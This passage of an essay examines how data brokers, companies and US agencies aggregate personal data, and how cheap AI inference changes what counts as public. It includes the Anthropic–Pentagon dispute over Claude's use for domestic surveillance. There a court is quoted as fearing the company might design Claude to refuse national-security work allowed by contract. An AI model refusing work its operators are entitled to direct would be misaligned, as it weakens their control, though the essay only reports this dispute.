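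Reputational pressure works best on companies that the public deals with directly. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that Instacart ended its price experiments 13 days after the investigation came out, although it still lets grocers test different discounts on different people. Few people have heard of Mobilewalla, so the public could hardly boycott it. Bad publicity apparently did make it stop collecting location data in 2022, but by then it had been doing so for years.

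Contracts have done little to protect the people whose data is sold. Mobilewalla ignored the exchanges' terms, and its suppliers gave only vague assurances that people had consented. Some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically checked only three to five of them, and only once. When a client asked for specific consent from Americans, an employee wrote, "This deal is dead." The people whose data was sold were not parties to any of these contracts and could not enforce them.

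Interviews with 35 people who build AI products, published in Communications of the ACM, found that complying with rules was one of their main reasons for working on privacy, but also led them to do no more than the rules required. American rules on this trade are still patchy. Since October 2026, Maryland has banned food retailers from using personal data to raise prices, according to Legis1 (2026), and New Jersey has passed a law covering groceries and other essentials. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Judiciary Hearing Reveals Bipartisan Support for Federal Action* (2026) describes substantial agreement between the parties that Congress should act.

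Against brokers, the FTC has relied mainly on its general power to stop unfair practices. Its final order against Mobilewalla banned the company from collecting auction data for any purpose except bidding, the first time the FTC had called that practice unfair. The FTC sued Kochava in 2022, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024) that selling so much data could plausibly be a harm in itself, because it deprives people of privacy. Kochava settled in May 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, so no trial tested the claim.

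The settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), stops Kochava and a related company from selling data about visits to medical facilities, religious organisations, schools, shelters, and military or federal law-enforcement sites, unless the person has agreed to it for a service they requested. The companies must also check that people consented to the collection of location data, and stop using it if they can't confirm consent. The list of sensitive places leaves out homes, political rallies, union offices and gay bars, so it would not have covered all the places in the priest's case.

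Notice & Comment, a law blog, criticises the order for restricting the sale of sensitive location data but not its use, so a broker could still analyse visits to cancer clinics itself. The order's definition of precise location data also excludes data used for fraud prevention and other security purposes, and data that federal agencies use for national security. The financial deterrent is also weak. Mondaq's *FTC Oversight Hearing* reports Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that consumers have recovered much less since the Supreme Court took away the FTC's power to obtain money under the provision it used against Kochava.

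## What governments can assemble, and how they differ from companies

Federal agencies buy from data brokers too, but they can also get records that no broker sells, by ordering someone to hand them over or by finding them in another department's files. An agency that combined these sources could build a fuller file on Joan Pruitt than her supermarket or any single broker could.

A government would also have to guess less than the supermarket, which can only infer from ginger sweets and cotton caps that Pruitt is having chemotherapy. If she had lost her job and enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the government would hold the bill for her treatment. Her tax return would show her income, and the county already has the deed with her daughter's name on it. Her main protection is that different offices keep these records for different purposes.

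### Compelling records

Police who suspect someone of a crime can ask a judge to order a phone company to produce that person's location history. This takes time and normally starts with a particular suspect, so most people escape scrutiny, much as they did under practical obscurity.

Governments have sometimes stretched their power to compel disclosure much further. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Each record gave the two phone numbers and the times the call started and ended, but not what anyone said. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Congress restricted the programme after the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed it, and later shut it down. The programme covered only call records, whereas agencies now buy data on locations,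 browsing, financial transactions and app use.

The NSA also intercepts communications abroad, and in the process picks up many Americans' messages and phone locations. A brief by two civil-liberties groups, attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), describes this and cites a 2013 news report that the agency was collecting nearly five billion phone-location records a day.

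### Buying them

The US government interprets the law as allowing agencies to buy personal data without suspecting anyone of a crime or getting a judge's approval. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, told Congress in January 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of location data from smartphones around the world. The DIA moved location data from inside the United States to a separate database. Staff could search that database only with permission from the DIA's lawyers, oversight office and senior leaders, who had granted it five times in two and a half years.

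ACLU and CDT object that the approvals were all internal. There were only five, which suggests that the rule had some effect, but that count doesn't show how many people each approval covered. Meanwhile, the agency was storing the movements of Americans whom nobody suspected of anything.

Other parts of the military bought tools that are easier to search. U.S. Special Operations Command paid for Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and see where else any of those phones has been. A user could draw the shape around Pruitt's cancer clinic and follow her phone home. Another supplier, X-Mode, paid app developers to include its code in their apps and sold the resulting location data to military customers. Its sources included a weather app, dating apps and a Muslim prayer app that, according to Just Security, had more than 98 million downloads worldwide.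 The DIA, the NSA and three other defence organisations have also bought access to "netflow" records of internet traffic, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection have bought phone location data in bulk as well. ICE has also used state, local and commercial databases to profile millions of US residents from their driving licences, number plates and utility records. Utility records are especially hard to avoid creating because a person can't easily live without electricity.

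### What the 2022 panel found

"Commercially available information" is the US government's term for data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. In January 2022 a panel of outside advisers reported on it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies. The panel's report, ODNI (2022), recommended first that the agencies catalogue what they were acquiring, because earlier attempts to work this out from purchasing records had failed. The agencies therefore could not have told the public how much they bought.

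The panel also argued that the agencies' rules rested on an outdated assumption that public information is seldom sensitive. The rules treated anything on sale to the public as public information and regulated it lightly. That was reasonable for newspapers but not for the location histories of millions of people. The panel observed that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had the same effect.

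But the panel recommended stricter rules rather than an end to the purchases. The Washington Times (2023) quotes its view that the agencies cannot "willingly blind" themselves to such data. Two years later the director's office moved closer to the critics' position, accepting in a statement (ODNI, 2024) that data which seems harmless on its own can raise significant privacy concerns when enough of it is aggregated with sophisticated tools. The government and its critics therefore agree that aggregation can do harm, but disagree about how tightly to limit it.

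### Merging files the government already holds

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which President Trump signed on 20 March, set out to remove barriers between federal databases. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and overpayments. Agency heads had 30 days to cancel or change guidance that hindered the sharing of unclassified records. They also had to secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data in third-party databases. These instructions apply only as far as existing law allows, but the order gives the public no right to enforce that limit.

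Sharing records can save money. If one office has recorded a pensioner's death and another is still paying her, comparing their lists stops the payments. This comparison needs only a few fields from each list, but the order authorised agencies to consolidate whole sets of records. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, argues that the order goes against good data security and serves the administration's deportation goals at the expense of privacy.

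The government's handling of Medicaid records supports part of that criticism. The federal agency that runs Medicaid agreed to share data with ICE, and more than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued in 2025. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, Medicaid officials improperly gave ICE data about millions of people in January 2026, and ICE passed it to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Federal officials said the data had been sent through a Microsoft Teams chat and had since been deleted from the chat.

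In April Judge Vince Chhabria had warned that the government would no longer be able to use Medicaid data for deportations if it kept improperly sharing the records of citizens and legal immigrants, NPR reports. Palantir says it has purged the dataset. The public learned of the transfer in July only because the states were already suing and could demand documents. People whose records were in the file would have had no other obvious way to find out.

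### How Palantir's tools link records

Palantir's software mostly joins records that its customers already hold or have bought. Its Gotham platform combines different kinds of data so that an analyst can see a person's routines, contacts and repeated journeys. ICE has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to find unknown connections between people and organisations by linking government and commercial databases. These systems typically matched records by an identifier, such as a name or phone number, that appeared in two datasets.

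ICE uses the result in a newer tool called ELITE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that the tool maps people ICE might deport, and that ICE uses it to find places where many of them could be living. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, an officer can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for the address, based on data from the health department and other agencies. ACLU adds that the dossier can include a photograph, a date of birth and an immigration file number. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir also has a $30 million contract through 2027 to build ICE a platform called ImmigrationOS for tracking immigrants' movements.

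Giving a confidence score with an address is more honest than giving the address alone, but the score's value depends on what the officer does with it. If a score of 80 meant that four in five addresses were current, officers who visited 1,000 addresses with that score would find 200 where the person no longer lived, and somebody else would probably answer the door at most of those.

LLMs can extend both these systems and brokers' files to unsorted text and to records with no shared identifier. They also make it easy to start a search with a characteristic instead of a name. Just Security gives the example of an analyst who asks which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against ICE.

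When searches like this cover a whole country, the people they look for are so rare that even a low error rate can make most matches wrong. Suppose 1,000 of about 260 million American adults are planning violence at a protest. A model that identified all of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other adults would produce a list of about 261,000 names, of which fewer than one in 250 would be correct.

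### British intelligence agencies

Much less is known about how intelligence agencies outside the United States combine personal data. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, looks mainly at the United Kingdom. It finds that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to gather and interpret large amounts of public and private data. They can probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements, and pick out targets. It also finds that British governments keep exempting the agencies from rules that bind other bodies, and Privacy International suspects most other countries do the same.

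The evidence is indirect. Privacy International worked from leaked documents, procurement notices and the agencies' own public remarks. In 2024, for example, the heads of MI6 and the CIA said their agencies used AI to summarise material and help find key information in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government gave its national-security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI. This is good evidence that the agencies want these abilities and are paying for them, but it doesn't show how often they use them on people in Britain.

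### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the military could use AI to assemble purchased data about Americans. Anthropic's model, Claude, was running on classified military networks under a contract that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

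Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for domestic mass surveillance. He wrote that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. His argument resembles Solove's from 2002, but Amodei stresses that AI could assemble the data automatically and about everyone.

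The Pentagon replied that no prohibition was needed. Its chief technology officer said law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* called such surveillance illegal and said the department had no interest in it. The administration also argued that a technology company should not control how the military operates.

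Amodei and the Pentagon could both be right, because they were using the word "surveillance" differently. The law limits the government's ability to intercept Americans' calls in bulk. But as Just Security explains, the government does not count buying data as surveillance, because it doesn't force anyone to hand the data over. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, the military could use an AI model to match purchased phone records to names, unless another rule prohibited it.

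Other companies accepted the Pentagon's approach. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but Axios reported in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the deal did not explicitly prohibit using purchased data.

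Axios also quotes two policy researchers on who should set the rules. Vivek Chilukuri thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, though he regretted the lack of clear rules. Steve Feldstein did not think a democracy should leave the rules to either the Pentagon or a company, however well intentioned. Feldstein's point seems hard to rebut, especially since the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with eight willing suppliers.

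#### What counts as mass surveillance

Some people who sided with Anthropic also found its terms vague. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, called the government's treatment of the company a gross abuse but pointed out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Cameras that film everyone who walks up to the Pentagon and compare their faces with those of known terrorists are mass surveillance, and they are legal. Tracking the spread of a disease counts too, on a literal reading. Anthropic had not made clear whether it objected only to collecting data in bulk or also to analysing data the government already had.

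Wittes suggested limiting the ban to covert, bulk acquisition of data about Americans for intelligence purposes without a warrant or other legal process. The ban would cover satellite images and bank records as well as communications, even if the acquisition was legal. It would not cover analysis of data that the government had already lawfully acquired.

This would be much clearer than Anthropic's wording, but it would leave out most of what worried Amodei. An agency could buy Pruitt's location history without Claude, then use Claude to link it to her name, her clinic and her forum posts. In Solove's terms, Wittes's definition covers collection but leaves out processing, which is where aggregation does its harm. Anthropic's vaguer phrase could cover that harm, but it would also cover many things the company presumably didn't want to stop.

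#### The litigation

On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Claude a supply-chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier out of defence contracts. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said the label affected customers only where they used Claude directly in work for the department. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

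Anthropic has won one case so far and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

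Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The two lawsuits concern procurement law and free speech, so even a final victory for Anthropic would not settle whether an agency may use AI to combine the data it buys.

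### The case for government use

Intelligence agencies have serious reasons for wanting commercial data. They told the 2022 panel that buying it can be cheaper and less risky than obtaining it secretly, and that they would be at a significant disadvantage if rival governments could use it and they could not. Some uses also protect people. The Department of Homeland Security said that a commercial database helps it tell people apart, which reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. Location data can help confirm that a surveillance target is abroad, as the law on foreign surveillance requires.

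The published examples of success are less helpful for judging the most disputed purchases, because none depended on following an individual American's phone. In one, NSA analysts used commercial data to find 49 more internet addresses linked to a hacking tool. Another involved using data on the movements of whole populations to plan disaster relief. In a third, Homeland Security used a catalogue of academic papers to identify foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown links to their countries' militaries. The agencies gave the panel more examples in classified briefings, so the case for the purchases may be stronger than the public examples suggest. The panel urged the agencies to publish more.

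Another weakness of the argument about rival governments is that an American agency that buys the same data as its rivals keeps up with them but doesn't stop them from buying it. The panel cited a Duke University study in which three of ten major brokers advertised that they could identify US military personnel. Restricting the sale of such data would protect those personnel, but the agency would also lose a source.

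### Companies and governments compared

The table compares the two kinds of holder in the United States.

| | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the person | Can raise prices, refuse service or sell the file | Can search, detain, prosecute, deport or stop benefits |
| Motive | Mainly profit | Security, law enforcement and fraud control, with priorities that change at elections |
| Reach | Customers, and strangers whose data is for sale | Nearly all residents, plus whatever it buys |
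| Ability to refuse | Some for shops and apps, little for brokers | Very little for taxes, licences and benefits |
| Transparency | Trade secrets, with access rights in some states | Public contracts and records laws, but secrecy for intelligence |
| Remedies | Regulators, lawsuits, bad publicity | Courts, legislatures and elections |
| Cost of an error | Often a bad advert, sometimes a lost job or home | Often a delay, sometimes a wrongful search or detention |

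Some people consider companies the greater danger because they create most of the files. App developers and brokers persuaded people to carry a tracking device by offering services such as weather forecasts, which no American agency could have ordered them to do. Companies also sell to a wider range of buyers, including stalkers and foreign spies, and the constitutional limits on searches generally don't bind them. They constantly use personal data on ordinary people, whereas an intelligence agency will probably never look at Pruitt. An agency also has to answer to judges and legislators at least some of the time, and voters can remove the people who run it.

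Others consider states the greater danger because of what they can do with a file. Kroger's profile of Hazem Salem got his sex, education and income wrong, which probably led to some badly chosen coupons. A similar mistake by a security agency could get someone denied a visa or put on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. Just Security argues that analysts are also likely to trust a computer's answer too much, and may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. An analyst may lose nothing by flagging too many people, whereas a company that pays for each advert loses money.

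Governments can also use a file against their critics. During the Vietnam War the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil-rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. In 2025 the State Department reportedly began using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts as part of a programme to revoke visas. A person who trusts the present government with a database also has to trust later ones, since records usually outlast the officials who collected them. A company can refuse to help, but the government can retaliate and find another supplier, as the Anthropic dispute shows.

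The argument from state power seems stronger when governments and companies hold the same file. But they increasingly do, which makes the distinction between them less useful. If ICE can buy a broker's location data, the people in it are exposed to arrest as well as advertising, and ICE inherits the broker's mistakes. Data also moves from government to companies, as when ICE sent Medicaid records to Palantir. A limit on government purchases would leave the same records on sale to an abusive ex-husband, while a limit on what brokers may sell would also close off one of the government's sources. Neither limit would affect what Pruitt has already had to tell the government herself.

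## Whether information that can be inferred counts as public

If Joan Pruitt complained that a broker had inferred her illness, or that an agency had bought the inference, both could reply that they had used nothing secret and that a fact anyone can work out is no longer private. That defence depends on an argument about cost.

### The cost argument

1. Many facts about people stayed private only because assembling the evidence cost more than the answer was worth.
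2. AI has cut that cost to a few dollars or less.
3. A fact that anyone can work out for a few dollars is public in effect.
4. Therefore, those facts are now public in effect.

The first premise has good support. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) points to the physical and technological barriers that protect privacy, and disputes that law is the main protection. Some of these barriers are explicit, such as a fence. Others are latent, such as the labour of reading through paper files, which protects privacy although nobody designed it to.

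On the second premise, Geist writes in *Is Data De-Identification Dead?* that identifying people from anonymous data is becoming possible "for anyone with an internet connection and an AI chatbot". His evidence is the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, but the people in it were not hiding their identities, so he may overstate how easy it is to identify people who are.

The argument implies that people search when V × p > C, where V is the value of knowing, p is the chance of getting the right answer and C is the cost of searching.

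Suppose an employer is choosing who will lead a year-long project, and would pay $2,000 to know whether Pruitt is seriously ill. A private investigator would charge $1,500 for 15 hours' work and have a 60 per cent chance of finding out. That chance is worth only $1,200 to the employer, who therefore doesn't hire him. An AI agent costs about $7, the upper end of what researchers have paid to identify an account's owner and compile a file. Even if the agent has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, that chance is worth $600, so the employer uses it. At these prices and odds, the answer must be worth at least $2,500 to justify hiring the investigator, compared with $24 for the agent.

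Checking a million strangers is harder to justify because most of them are healthy. The table is based on the assumptions that one in a hundred is seriously ill, that the success rates stay the same, and that having a model read a file costs one cent. It counts a wrong answer as worth nothing rather than as a loss.

| Method | Cost per person | Cost for a million | Value per sick person found needed to break even |
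|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | $1,500 | $1.5 billion | $250,000 |
| Agent searching the web | $7 | $7 million | About $2,300 |
| Model reading files the searcher already holds | 1 cent | $10,000 | About $3 |

The investigators' work would take 15 million hours, or 7,500 people working full time for a year, which in practice only a state could arrange. A life insurer that saves $20,000 by turning away a sick applicant could afford the agents. The salesman who would pay $50 to learn of an illness could not afford them, but a supermarket chain could read its own customers' files and sell him a list at a profit.

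Surveillance has shown the same pattern before. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* reports that Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani found that the cost per target of police tools such as GPS trackers and drones usually approaches zero as the number of targets grows. Cheap searching therefore helps an organisation that already holds a million files much more than it helps a curious individual.

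### Four objections

#### Unequal access

The agent in this example can read Pruitt's forum posts and perhaps the county deed, but not her gym log or her loyalty account. The third premise is about what "anyone" can work out, and most people can't get those records. Hartzog (2019) points out in *The Public Information Fallacy* that calling information freely accessible always means guessing the knowledge, resources and motives of an imaginary member of the public. A judge who imagines a neighbour with a search engine will reach a different answer from one who imagines a data broker.

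The best reply is that records don't stay with the companies that collected them, because brokers sell them and hackers leak them. A model can also make up for some of the missing records by inferring more from the open ones. This reply works well for home addresses, which people-search sites sell to anyone. It works badly for purchases, because no site lets a stranger look up Pruitt and see that she bought ginger sweets.

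#### Room for denial

If a neighbour reads the deed, Pruitt can't deny that her daughter is on it. But if he guesses from the cotton caps that Pruitt has cancer, she can say they were for her sister, and he can't be sure that she is lying. An inference establishes only a probability, which is often low for rare conditions.

However, being able to deny an inference protects people much less from automated decisions than from gossip, because many people who use inferences don't need to be sure. Suppose the life insurer saves $20,000 by refusing a sick applicant and loses $1,000 in profit by refusing a healthy one. It gains on average by refusing anyone whose chance of being ill is above one in 21, or about 5 per cent. It would therefore gain by using a model whose flags are right only 8 per cent of the time, even though 92 of every 100 people it refused would be healthy. Pruitt's denial wouldn't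 help her, because the insurer doesn't need to ask her.

#### Discoverable and known

People may be able to discover a fact that nobody yet knows. In 1975 Oliver Sipple helped foil an attempt to assassinate President Ford, and newspapers then revealed that he was gay. He had marched in gay parades, and hundreds of people in several cities already knew, but his parents and siblings did not. A California appeal court rejected his privacy claim because the fact was already public. His relatives could have found out earlier, but that would have been little comfort to him when they read it in a newspaper.

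Trade-secret law treats information that is easy to discover much like information people already know. As Hartzog explains, a company can lose protection for information that is "generally known" or "readily ascertainable", the latter meaning that a rival could find it without much time, trouble or expense. More people will also look for information as it becomes easier to find, and an AI agent may make the link without being asked, as some did in the InferLink experiment.

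The reply is only partly convincing. We can reasonably expect a company to guard its formulas, but not a patient to guard every remark about gloves. And most people who could look into Pruitt's health have no reason to, so for them V is zero and even an effortless search isn't worth doing.

#### Possible and permissible

In 2016 Danish researchers published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences. When critics objected, one of the researchers replied that the data was "already public". The users had written those answers for possible partners, and being able to copy them with a program doesn't make it right to do so. Hartzog argues that "public" has no settled meaning in law, and that calling something public is a value judgement that people present as a description.

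In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani start from the same falling costs as the cost argument, but conclude that a new technique probably violates people's expectation of privacy when it removes a protection that the old costs provided. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) add that mass surveillance with AI is a policy choice, which societies can still refuse through bans and limits on keeping data.

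The best reply is that a prohibition protects no one if people can safely ignore it. This is a serious problem, but the cost rule also suggests how a prohibition could work. Ford (2016), in *Unilateral Invasions of Privacy*, argues that people who might invade someone's privacy respond readily to changes in costs and benefits, so the law can deter them by changing either. Suppose the fine for an unlawful search is $10,000 and regulators catch one search in a hundred. That adds $100 to the expected cost of each search. The insurer's searches are worth at most $60 each, so it would stop. Looking at Pruitt is worth $600 to the employer, so it would continue unless regulators caught about 6 per cent of searches. A prohibition can therefore stop mass searching much more easily than one person with a strong motive.

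### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains more precisely what might be wrong with a search that is technically easy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit the setting it came from and respect that setting's norms. A patient can tell a doctor about a rash and still object if the doctor tells the patient's boss.

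Fully describing a flow of information requires specifying whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms of the transfer. The table compares Pruitt's forum post with a life insurer's use of it.

| | The post | The insurer's use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pruitt, as "heronwater" | Pruitt, under her own name |
| Sender | Pruitt | A broker that copied the forum |
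| Recipient | Other gardeners | A life insurer |
| Type of information | A question about gloves | A probable cancer diagnosis |
| Terms of transfer | Free to read, in the hope of advice | Sold without her knowledge, to decide on her application |

The subject is the same woman, but everything else has changed. It is accepted for insurers to learn about illness by asking the applicant or getting her permission to see her records, because she then knows what they are looking at and can correct it. Buying the inference gives the insurer the same type of information without those safeguards, so it breaks the norms of both the forum and the insurance application.

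A practice that breaks a norm may still be justified, because some norms are bad or out of date. In a passage of her 2009 book quoted by Internet2, Nissenbaum recommends comparing the old practice with the new one by how well each serves the values of its setting. The insurer could fairly argue that applicants who hide an illness push up everyone else's premiums, but it can already ask about illness and refuse to pay if the applicant lied. On balance the new practice looks worse, because the inference would help the insurer catch some liars but also lead it to turn away many healthy people who would never learn why.

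A British case shows why it helps to consider all five parameters. In 2014 the charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned public tweets for signs of suicidal thoughts and alerted people who followed the writer. Samaritans said privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. The recipients could already read every tweet, and the app was meant to help. But it turned passing remarks into a warning about someone's mental health, without telling the writer. Samaritans withdrew it after protests, within nine days of its launch.

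*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, acknowledges that contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science. Nissenbaum (2007) offers it as a way to evaluate flows of information rather than as a full definition of privacy. Its main weakness is that it relies on existing norms. New tools may not have established norms, and a practice that starts as a violation can become normal if companies continue it for ten years. The theory's comparison of values is meant to prevent this, but people who disagree about what insurance is for will also disagree about the result of that comparison.

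### Privacy as control

Others define privacy by the person's control rather than by the setting. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote the legal scholar Charles Fried's definition of privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". By this definition, Pruitt loses privacy when she can no longer decide who learns of her illness, even if every clue came from a public page. But she can control only what she knows she is revealing, and she had no idea that anyone could infer cancer from a question about gloves.

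Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that a person can waive a right only on purpose, so someone who publishes one fact keeps her right to privacy over any other fact she didn't realise it revealed. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who puts her DNA sequence online to encourage donations to research. A geneticist works out from the sequence that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel didn't mean to make the disorder public, so in their view he violates her right to privacy.

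The theory has an awkward consequence, which they accept. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deliberately deduced her disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody. They soften this by adding that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference he can't help making, and that a good enough reason can justify an infringement. The duty also covers only facts that the observer has reason to think the person wants to keep private. An insurer would have reason to think this about cancer.

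Some critics of control are also more concerned with workable law than with Holmes. Bambauer argues that American lawmakers should stop treating personal data like property and instead define zones of privacy and safe harbours that apply regardless of consent. Inference strengthens that argument, because a model trained on strangers' data can reveal things about Pruitt that she had no chance to withhold.

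### Reasoning from public facts

The opposite view is that merely drawing a conclusion about someone does not wrong them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that looking at someone or listening to him can breach his right to privacy, but that "simply knowing something about him" never does. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, builds on this with his Inference Principle, which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

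In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that dialysis implies kidney failure, but Tom does. Tom learned one fact from Smith and the other from a textbook, and Mainz finds it hard to see how putting them together could be wrong. He compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps.

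Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's theory demands too much. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His new neighbour owns one and loves talking about it, but keeps his politics private. If Tim hears about the truck, he can't help inferring that the neighbour probably votes Republican. Mainz argues that, on this theory, Tim should put his fingers in his ears when the neighbour starts describing the truck. This is a good objection to any theory on which the deduction itself is morally wrong.

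But the principle justifies less of the insurer's conduct than it seems to. It applies only to information obtained legitimately, and Mainz concedes that companies have obtained much personal data illegitimately. Mobilewalla's auction data is a likely example. He also accepts that using an inference can be wrong even when making it is not. Besides drawing a conclusion about Pruitt's health, the insurer stores it, which means others could steal or buy it, and uses it to reject her application.

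Another problem with the comparison with Nozick is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful whole. Anyone may glance at Pruitt in the street, but someone who notes every sighting of her for a year is stalking her. Mainz could answer that the stalker wrongs her by tracking her, not by what he infers from it. That seems right, but then much of what data brokers do would be wrong too. So although Mainz and his opponents disagree sharply about Holmes, they could still agree that the insurer acted wrongly.

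### Brin's case for mutual transparency

The science-fiction writer David Brin would rather let everyone watch than try to restrict watching. In "The Challenge of an Open Society", the opening chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and an officer arrests a shoplifter gently because she knows that people are watching. Brin thinks laws against the cameras would fail because the rich and powerful would use them anyway, and that the only choice is therefore who gets to see the pictures.

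In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) objects that the same information is more useful to people who already have power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases and put you on a watch list, but seeing the officer's card gives you almost nothing. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent. Given two units of information, someone with an exponent of 1 gains 2 units of power, while someone with an exponent of 3 gains 8. He wants openness for officials and privacy for everyone else. He cites Erik Crespo, a teenager who secretly recorded his own police interrogation. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo a shorter sentence and charged the detective with perjury.

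Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that elites would end up deciding who counts as an elite, and would exempt themselves. He thinks citizens can make up for their weakness by joining campaign groups and setting powerful institutions against each other. He also compares society to a restaurant where diners could easily eavesdrop but mostly don't, because others would see them. Paper screens between the tables would make snooping easier, since nobody could catch the snoop.

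Brin is right that watching officials has made some of them more accountable, as Crespo's case shows. But his restaurant works because a diner can see who is staring, and Pruitt can't see a model processing her posts. Mutual transparency would need at least a record of who had searched for her and what they had concluded. Even then, the exchange would be unequal, because Pruitt couldn't refuse the insurer's chief executive life insurance if she learned that he had cancer too.

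### Which facts are effectively public

Anyone can now easily learn where many Americans live, who their relatives are and what property they own. The argument that information becomes public when it is easy to find works best for facts like these, because they are already on record and often only the effort of finding the record kept them obscure. The name behind a pseudonymous account can be just as easy to find if the owner has written a lot about an unusual job or project, but probably not if the posts are few and general.

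Information about people's purchases, daily movements and many illnesses is available mainly to powerful organisations that hold personal data. A supermarket, a location data broker or a public health insurer can look it up or infer it, while a neighbour with an AI agent usually can't. Calling this information "effectively public" is misleading, because the only people who can learn it are a small group that the person didn't choose.

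Given enough of someone's ordinary writing, a stranger can often guess their home city, age or occupation accurately enough to be useful. Guesses about rare traits are much weaker, though an insurer may still profit from acting on them. A reader of the gardening forum could make only a weak guess about Pruitt's chemotherapy, her supermarket could make a better one, and whoever pays her hospital bill has a record of it. If she had bought nothing unusual, posted nothing and paid in cash, her chemotherapy would not be effectively public in any of these senses.

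## How cheap inference changes what people disclose and what others may look for

When Joan Pruitt joined the gardening forum and took the supermarket's loyalty card, neither disclosure looked risky. People who learn what AI can infer may start to disclose less, and that may then count against them.

### What consent can't foresee

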